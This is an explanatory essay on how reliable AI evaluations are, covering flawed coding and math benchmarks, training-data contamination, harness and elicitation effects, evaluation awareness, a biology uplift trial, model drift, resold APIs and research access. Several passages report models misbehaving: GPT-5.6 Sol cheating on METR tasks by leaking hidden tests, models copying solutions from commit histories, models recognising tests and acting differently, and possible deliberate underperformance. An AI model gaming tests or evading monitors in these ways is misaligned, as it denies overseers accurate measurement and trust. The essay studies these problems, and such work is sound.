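SWE-bench Verified was until recently a standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks comes from an issue report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests. It passes if the tests for the new behaviour succeed and the older tests still do. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three engineers had reviewed each one for faults.

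The reviewers who screened SWE-bench Verified missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions over implementation details. For example, one test file imports a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had left out, such as two further bugs in a task that described only one.

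The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures may have come from faulty tasks rather than from the models. The true share of faulty tasks could be higher, because the audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, then marked 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. In a separate review, with five engineers per task, engineers marked 249 (34.1%). Some faults raise scores instead of lowering them, because weak tests let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, yet the best models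 had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they were passing many broken tasks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found errors on a similar scale in FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The corrected and removed problems made up 42% of the original set, including 19 of the 50 in the hardest tier.

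An outsider could have found the SWE-bench faults without access to any model, because the tasks and tests are public, and at least one person did. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a contributor describes auditing the full set, finding 15–24% of the cases unsolvable, and getting no reply after raising the issue with the maintainers. By contrast, Epoch publishes only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so an outside mathematician who suspected errors in the rest could not have checked. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset.

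### Answers seen in training

Epoch has a good reason for keeping its problems private. The questions and answers of a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, and a high score may then reflect memorization.

OpenAI first noticed contamination in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering, that a version of the software from around that time had introduced the parameter, so hidden tests would check for it.

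OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. Gemini reproduced details of one task's description and fix word for word when given only the task's ID number. Claude quoted a comment from the corrected code verbatim. GPT-5 had the correct answers while it asked its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

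Any researcher with customer accounts at the three companies could have run these interviews. But prompting can confirm contamination but can't rule it out, because a model that fails to recite an answer may still have learned from it. Ruling it out would require searching the training data, which normally only the developer can do. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but did not estimate how many points this adds to a score.

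Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Testers can catch this by reading the record of each run, as long as it shows every command the model issued.

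### The software around the model

A test of a language model always includes a harness, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation measured how much difference a harness can make. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number that people took.

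ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same semi-private games. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses the record when it gets long.

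ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort.

Both scores are valid for some purpose. The Standard harness suits comparisons between models because every model works under the same conditions, though those conditions may penalise a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning. The Provider Adapter is closer to what customers use, but if each developer supplies its own memory features, a gap between two companies' scores reflects their software as well as their models.

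Comparing scores across the two harnesses has no such justification, but news coverage widely set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that ARC Prize had tested with the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch report did the same. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol's 7.8%.

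An outsider can find harness effects with ordinary paid access, if the developer offers the relevant settings to customers. The games ARC Prize used are semi-private, but 25 demonstration games are open to anyone. Cost may be the bigger obstacle, since ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra add up to about $360,000.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's best performance. If the effort is too weak, the score understates what the model can do. OpenAI suspected this when Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, since the same model had completed much longer video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the poor result to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest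 messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI's engineers switched on retained reasoning and replaced the deletion with automatic summaries. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve every game refers to completing them, which is easier than completing them efficiently. A developer has an interest in showing that its model is better than a critic's test suggests, but others could check this result because both settings are available to customers and the public games are free to play.

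Weak elicitation mostly leads testers to underestimate what a model can do. If a model succeeds at a task without cheating, it has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt or settings. This matters most when a developer wants to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. A low score supports that claim only if the tester tried hard to draw out the ability, and a model may also underperform on purpose.

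Outsiders are at a disadvantage here even when they can use every setting, because the developer knows how it trained the model to work. For its evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) received OpenAI's setup guide for third-party assessors and a "railfree" version of the model, neither of which a university researcher with a customer account gets. The railfree version presumably helps a tester tell whether the model can't do a task or is refusing to.

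### How to count cheating

METR's main measure of capability is the 50% time horizon. Its researchers estimate how long each software task takes a skilled person, and then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 they tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model they had tested with the same harness.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The resulting estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

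| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Each row can be defended as a measure of something different. Counting a stolen answer as a failure makes sense as a measure of usefulness, because the answer is worthless to a customer who wants working software. It may underestimate ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as successes is hard to justify as a measure of software engineering, but the ability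 to find such exploits is worth measuring for somebody worried about a model breaking out of its restrictions.

METR, the outside evaluator, regards none of the three numbers as robust, so its own measurement failed. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had shared with it.

Someone with customer access could rerun a set of software tasks and look for exploits in the code that the model submits, but this catches only cheating that leaves traces in the model's visible actions. METR also had Sol's raw chain of thought, where a model may write that it is looking for the hidden tests. Even so, METR could report only the cheating it detected. It warned that later models might learn to hide misbehaviour from monitors, and that a standard pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out because doing so requires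 deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and the test then loses ecological validity. The model might behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

In their 2025 study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking rules or withholding important information. Afterwards the models took far fewer covert actions in tests. But their reasoning also included more statements that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that such reasoning reduces covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

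Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) have since measured more directly, in *EvalDetectBench*, how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They showed these to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and the newest model in each closed model family did best.

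The measurement also has validity problems. Every model rated transcripts from Claude models as less test-like than transcripts from other models. The identity of the model that wrote a real transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction. They also found that earlier work had not fully drawn out some models' ability to recognise tests. A fixed set of questions, chosen because it suited one model, lowered AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for each model. The benchmark shows only that models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it.

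Researchers can study unprompted recognition by reading what models write. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model made such remarks so often that the results would have been unreliable.

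These remarks may not accurately reflect what is going on inside the model. Heidari and colleagues looked for internal signs of test recognition in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, in which one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the activations for the paired prompts to get a direction, then measured how far along it the activations for other prompts lay. At the best layer of each model, this measure separated ordinary user prompts from prompts in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. But these two kinds of prompt also differ in subject and style, so the measure may partly reflect those differences.

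When the same models answered the honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's written answers showed no sign that it recognized a test. A prompt's internal score for how test-like it was also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlations were below 0.19 and mostly no better than those from a random direction. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, the models they tried did talk more about being tested, so the direction has some connection to what models write.

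Evidence suggests that the remarks also matter less for behaviour than one might expect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues from the same year, in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. This fits poorly with the Apollo and OpenAI result, though the effect may well differ between models and kinds of test. If Knecht and colleagues are right about most models, an evaluator who gives up because of frequent remarks may be too cautious. But given what Heidari and colleagues found, a model that makes no such remarks offers little reassurance either.

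The access an outsider needs depends on the question. Li and colleagues needed only interface access and collections of real conversations, most of them public. Heidari and colleagues needed to read and change activations, so they worked on open-weight models, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on a closed model unless its developer cooperates. The most direct check would compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour towards actual users, but for a closed model, the developer holds most of the records needed.

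### From test scores to help in a laboratory

Even a benchmark with sound items, no contamination and honest answers may fail to predict what happens when people use the model. The most careful test of this so far comes from biology. Leading models outperform experts on questions about laboratory protocols and virology, and many people worry that the models could help a novice make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether access to such models helps novices with the physical laboratory work.

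Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone through tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

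The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though this difference just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step.

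The benchmarks could accurately measure what models know and still mislead about how much the models help people. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Some of the skill is physical, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. Participants probably also failed to get all they could from the models, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap. We can't tell from the trial how much each explanation contributes.

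The result also cannot exclude a substantial effect. There were only nine successes in total, and two more in the model group would have put it ahead of the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than that. They calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

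After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is useful evidence against a very large effect on the average task. It deserves less weight than the main outcome would have had in a larger trial, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. "No significant difference" is a poor summary of these results for anyone deciding how worried to be.

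The trial was also out of date when it was published on 18 February 2026. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They got GPT-5 only on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Five days after publication, OpenAI released its contamination study of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all newer than any model in the trial. Hong and colleagues point out that people are getting better at using models, and that newer specialised tools make fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the main places participants got stuck. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

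Outsiders can run such a trial, as this group did, but they need more than a customer account. They need models without the usual safety classifiers, a suitable laboratory and money to pay participants for two months. Access to models before release would let them start perhaps weeks earlier, but it would not shorten the laboratory work or the six months between the last session and the published result.

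## Knowing which model was tested, and repeating the test

Participants in the biology trial got new models partway through, and the researchers could record the dates because the developers had announced the releases. But a developer can also change a closed model without announcing it, so a test result applies only to whichever version was running on the day of the test.

An outsider sends a request to a name, such as "gpt-5", and the developer's servers decide what happens next. Without changing the name, the developer can:

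- replace the weights with an updated version
- send some requests to a fallback model, for example when demand is high or a request looks dangerous
- edit the standing instructions, which users normally can't see
- add or tighten filters
- change the default sampling settings or the amount of reasoning

These changes can look the same from outside. If a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) works in May and fails in July, the cause could be new weights, a new instruction or a new filter.

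Developers reduce the problem by offering dated snapshots. The name "gpt-5-2025-08-07" refers to one version, while OpenAI can point "gpt-5" at a newer one. Researchers who use the undated name therefore risk testing a different model when they repeat a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same undated name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

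### The 2023 drift study

The best-known study of such drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its first version attracted attention particularly for finding that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

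*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, traced much of this collapse to the choice of questions. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The post also reports a test on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases, neither version did the divisions needed to check.

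The revised study uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. To reach 84.0%, the March version must have classified many of the composites correctly. The newsletter's result probably differs because it left out numbers with a factor below 30, which make up about 95% of the composites in the range. The March version could probably identify an even number as composite and still fail on the product of two large primes. The June version's score is roughly what a model would get by calling every number composite. That version had also stopped showing its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

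The scoring of code had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as given and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed was 70% for the June version, up from 52% for the earlier one.

AI as Normal Technology concluded that the study had found changes in behaviour but no loss of capability. That seems right, though a researcher who reuses a fixed prompt gets a different score in either case. Several other changes are hard to attribute to scoring. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. With a popular jailbreak, it directly answered 78% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June, so a safety finding from March was out of date by June. On a medical exam, its score fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%,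 but 12.2% of its answers changed.

Randomness explains only a little of the change between versions. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of the survey questions, while two runs of the same version differed on 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June.

### When a version disappears

Chen and colleagues could compare the two snapshots because OpenAI offered both at once. At the time, OpenAI kept a snapshot for only three months, according to *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a post from the same newsletter when it was called AI Snake Oil.

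The post was a response to OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex, its model for writing code. On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex that Thursday. AI Snake Oil found 96 papers with Codex in their abstracts, and probably missed others. After complaints, OpenAI said that researchers could apply for continued access for a limited period, but did not say how long that would be or who would qualify.

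Notice periods are longer now. In late 2026, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, which could include a government order. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It stated no reason, although the six-month minimum would seem to apply to both. It scheduled the shutdown of GPT-5 and o3, two of the models in the biology trial, for 11 December 2026, less than ten months after the trial's results came out. Fine-tuned versions shut down with the model they were built on. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but they have to ask the sales team.

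Anthropic promises less notice than OpenAI before retiring a model, but it also promises to preserve model weights, which OpenAI's deprecation policy does not. *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and requests to a model fail once it is retired. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It lists restrictions on research among the downsides of retirement, but does not promise outsiders access to the preserved models, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in line with their number.

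A model can also become unavailable to new researchers before its provider retires it. On 18 September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already been using them. Sceptical researchers who hadn't used the models can't rerun another group's Gemini 2.5 study to check it, though the original group still can. When Google retires a version, it deactivates it permanently. To repeat a test years later, a university would need a research interface with stable versions, which none of these policies provides.

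### Testing whether two samples share a source

An outsider can detect some changes without the developer's help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from a service with answers from a reference copy and ask whether both could have come from the same source. Because of sampling, comparing single answers would not work. A typical test has five steps:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and draw ten answers to each from the reference copy.
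2. Draw ten answers to each prompt from the service, with the same sampling settings.
3. For each prompt, compare the answers in pairs and record how often two answers have the same character in the same position.
4. Average these matches over pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the service's sample, and pairs with one answer from each. Then calculate D = (within reference) + (within service) − 2 × (across).
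5. Shuffle all the answers into two random piles, recalculate D, and repeat this many times. If random piles rarely give a D as large as the real one, the samples probably have different sources.

If the two sources are identical, answers match across the samples about as often as within them, so D is close to zero. If instead answers match 20% of the time within the reference sample, 21% within the service's sample and 19% across the two, then D = 0.20 + 0.21 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.03.

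In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. The alterations included watermarking and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money). The test was much less likely to detect the mildest quantisation. It often detected fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

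In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (each one model at one provider) for Meta's open-weight Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's weights run at both full and half precision. They flagged 11 of the 31, including all four at Perplexity and three of the four at Amazon. On one task, Perplexity's version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

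A flag does not prove that a provider was cheating or that its version was worse. An error in the sampling settings can also cause a flag, and the distance between two versions was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy on coding tasks. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies audited. Together's endpoints passed every test.

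Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model. They can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which may show that something has changed but not which model produced the earlier answers. Still, collecting 250 answers during a study costs very little and lets a researcher check later whether the service still behaves the same way.

### Resellers and the 187 papers

The uncertainty is greater when a researcher doesn't buy access from the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines services it calls shadow APIs. These services resell access to frontier models, often in regions the developers do not serve, and do not document where they send requests.

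To find shadow APIs, the team started with papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of 2,113 papers with public code, 92 had code that called a language model through an interface, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search with each new address until they found no more. They identified 17 services and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where official access is restricted.

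The figure of 187 is therefore a count of papers whose code pointed to one of these services. It may be too low, since it leaves out papers without public code. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun any of the studies, so the figure does not show how many had wrong results. They audited three of the 17 services, with eight models at each, between September and December 2025.

The study identified the model behind each endpoint with a fingerprinting tool, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. In a trial with known models, the tool was right 96% of the time. Even so, some of the eleven mismatches look doubtful. Four matched a larger or newer model from the same company, and a reseller who wants to save money has little reason to make that swap. Two endpoints sold as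 GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model that small should have done far worse. Either the tool was wrong, or the resellers were switching between models.

The differences in behaviour are stronger evidence that researchers should not treat these services as the official ones. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers, although the fingerprints matched. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. Under one jailbreak, the official version scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold versions about 0.67, so a safety study using a reseller would have understated the risk. By the time the paper was written, four of the 17 services had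 closed.

### Proving which model answered

Model identity is one of the few properties of a large model that can be specified exactly, as the claim that a particular answer came from a particular set of weights. In principle, a developer could prove this claim without revealing the weights.

One way to confirm which model is running is a signed attestation from the hardware. Some processors have a protected area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When the model loads, the processor computes a hash of the software and weights, a short code that changes if any part of them changes. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A user can check the signature and compare the hash with the one for the version that an evaluator tested. If the hash also covers the standing instructions, filters and routing, a user can detect unannounced changes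 to those too. The user has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the chip.

Zhang and colleagues recommend attested services for open-weight models, where anyone can compute the correct hash. For a closed model, the evaluator would need to see the hash during the test. Attestation should add fairly little computation, because the processor does its usual work and adds only encryption and a signature. However, the developer needs suitable hardware and has to publish a new hash with every update.

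A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. With each answer, the developer sends a proof that those weights produced the answer from the user's prompt. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights.

The difficulty is how long the proof takes to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier, and in 2024 they judged such methods too slow for large language models. Proof systems have probably become faster since then. But a 500-token answer takes 500 predictions from a far larger network, so proving would have to become enormously faster before a company could attach a proof to every reply. Proving a random sample of replies would take less computation, but it would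 work only if the company couldn't tell in advance which ones it would have to prove.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Knowing exactly which model was tested is of limited use to a critic who can no longer run it. How much the critic can still check depends on what "repeating the test" means.

Repeating a run means sending the same prompts to the same model with the same settings. Outsiders can't do this once the model is no longer available. Even while it is available, they have to compare the two runs statistically.

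Reproducing an analysis means recalculating the results from the original answers. This is still possible after the model becomes unavailable if the researchers saved the prompts, raw answers and scoring code. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and answers, so AI as Normal Technology could show that every number tested was prime and that the model had listed divisions without doing them. Zhang and colleagues urge researchers to also record the service's address, the model version and the date, and to report all of these with the results.

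Replicating a finding means testing the claim again with new data, often on another model. This works for a claim about language models in general, which becomes stronger if it holds on several models, but not for a claim about one retired model. As AI Snake Oil pointed out after the Codex withdrawal, when a result fails to appear on a newer model, nobody can tell whether the models differ or the original paper was flawed. Researchers who use open-weight models avoid this problem as long as somebody keeps a copy of the weights and can afford to run the model.

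Saved answers also cannot settle a new question. If a critic suspects that a closed model behaved well only because it recognised the test, somebody has to send the same model new prompts to check. Once the model is retired, only the developer can do that, and only if it has kept the weights.

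## Kinds of access and the research questions each one opens

Access to a model consists of separate permissions. A researcher may be able to send prompts to a closed model but not fine-tune it, or may be able to fine-tune it without knowing what data the developer trained it on. The permissions a developer grants determine which questions a researcher can investigate.

### Five kinds of access

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sort the permissions into five kinds. (Structured access is controlled access that permits research without handing over the model.)

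- Sampling means sending prompts and collecting the answers automatically. It may include a choice of how the software draws each token, and a view of the probabilities it draws from.
- Fine-tuning means training the finished model further. Researchers can supply example answers, use reinforcement learning, or write their own loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces.
- Inspecting means reading the model's weights, activations or gradients.
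- Modifying means changing weights or activations, often while the model runs. A researcher can set one component to zero and see what the model can no longer do, or copy activations from one prompt into the processing of another.
- Information covers the training data, the architecture and the training procedure. Bucknall and Trager also put extra versions of the model here. These include checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as size.

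Researchers can sometimes modify a model without inspecting it, for example by switching off a component and learning from the result without seeing the component's weights. A developer could in principle allow such experiments through an interface while keeping the weights private. One researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed warned that this would still reveal how many components the model has and how large they are.

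Many papers use a coarser scale. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and seeing outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of the internals, and white-box access as full access to the system. It adds "outside-the-box" access, which means access to information about how the developer built and deployed the model. It also describes "de facto white-box" access, where a researcher can run any computation on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

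The boundaries of this scale vary between papers. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Their black-box category includes access to a version of the model without safety training and the ability to turn off its filters, neither of which an ordinary customer gets. So when an evaluator reports "black-box access", readers need a list of what the evaluator could do.

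### What researchers went without in 2023

In April 2023, Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers on AI safety to see how researchers had accessed the models they studied. They started with papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, then added relevant papers that cited those.

| Authors' main affiliation | Model built in-house | Interface only | Open-source model | Mixed |
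|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company (37 papers) | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| University (18) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Both (10) | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Company authors mostly studied their own organisation's models, and academics mostly studied open ones. The sample somewhat exaggerates this difference because the collection of papers began with organisations that tend to have their own models. Access also varied by subject, which may be more informative. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation relied on a commercial interface alone, but none of the 19 on alignment (making models act as people intend) or the 25 on interpretability did. Nearly three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, which commercial interfaces hardly offered at the time.

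A count of published papers leaves out abandoned projects, so Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said that access could determine whether a project went ahead. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, which was impossible without a practical way to fine-tune. The largest open models were too costly and complicated to use instead.

Other researchers wanted to study abilities that only the largest models had, such as variable binding, where a user tells the model that x and y stand for particular words and then uses the letters in their place. GPT-4 did this easily, but an open model with 20 billion weights struggled, and there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind an ability in a model that barely has it. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, so the example is dated, but the same problem arises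 whenever a new ability appears only in closed models.

Eight researchers complained that they knew too little about the models they were using. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a writer known as janus, attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training with human feedback. Janus then learned from several sources that the model had not had such training, which invalidated the explanation but not the observations. Another team decided against comparing two OpenAI model families because it could not tell whether the training it wanted to study was the only difference between them.

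Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs", interfaces designed for outside research. These would offer more information about the model, output probabilities, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, access to model families, and versions that stay available after newer ones are released. In August 2023, OpenAI's commercial interface showed the probabilities of up to five likely next tokens and allowed fine-tuning of its base GPT-3 models. Anthropic's and Google's interfaces offered neither as standard.

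The recommended interface would not let researchers inspect or modify a model's internals, because Bucknall and Trager thought the internals too sensitive and the methods that use them too immature. They proposed sharing the more sensitive information only with trusted researchers who agree to keep it confidential, but acknowledged that these researchers might be unable to publish results that depend on it.

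### How many samples one probability replaces

Output probabilities may sound like a minor convenience, but they can save a tester thousands of queries. Suppose a tester wants to know how likely a model is to give a particular one-token answer, such as "B", and the true probability is 0.001. An interface that reports log-probabilities returns the natural logarithm of this number, −6.91, in a single request. The tester converts it back:

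> e^(−6.91) ≈ 0.001

A tester who sees only outputs has to estimate the probability of "B" by counting how often it appears. By the same calculation as for rare failures, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Those samples contain three "B"s on average, so the standard error of the estimate is about 58% of the true value. Reducing the standard error to 10% takes about 100,000 samples. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with little time can partly compensate by using log-probabilities, because fewer samples are then needed for a statistically significant result.

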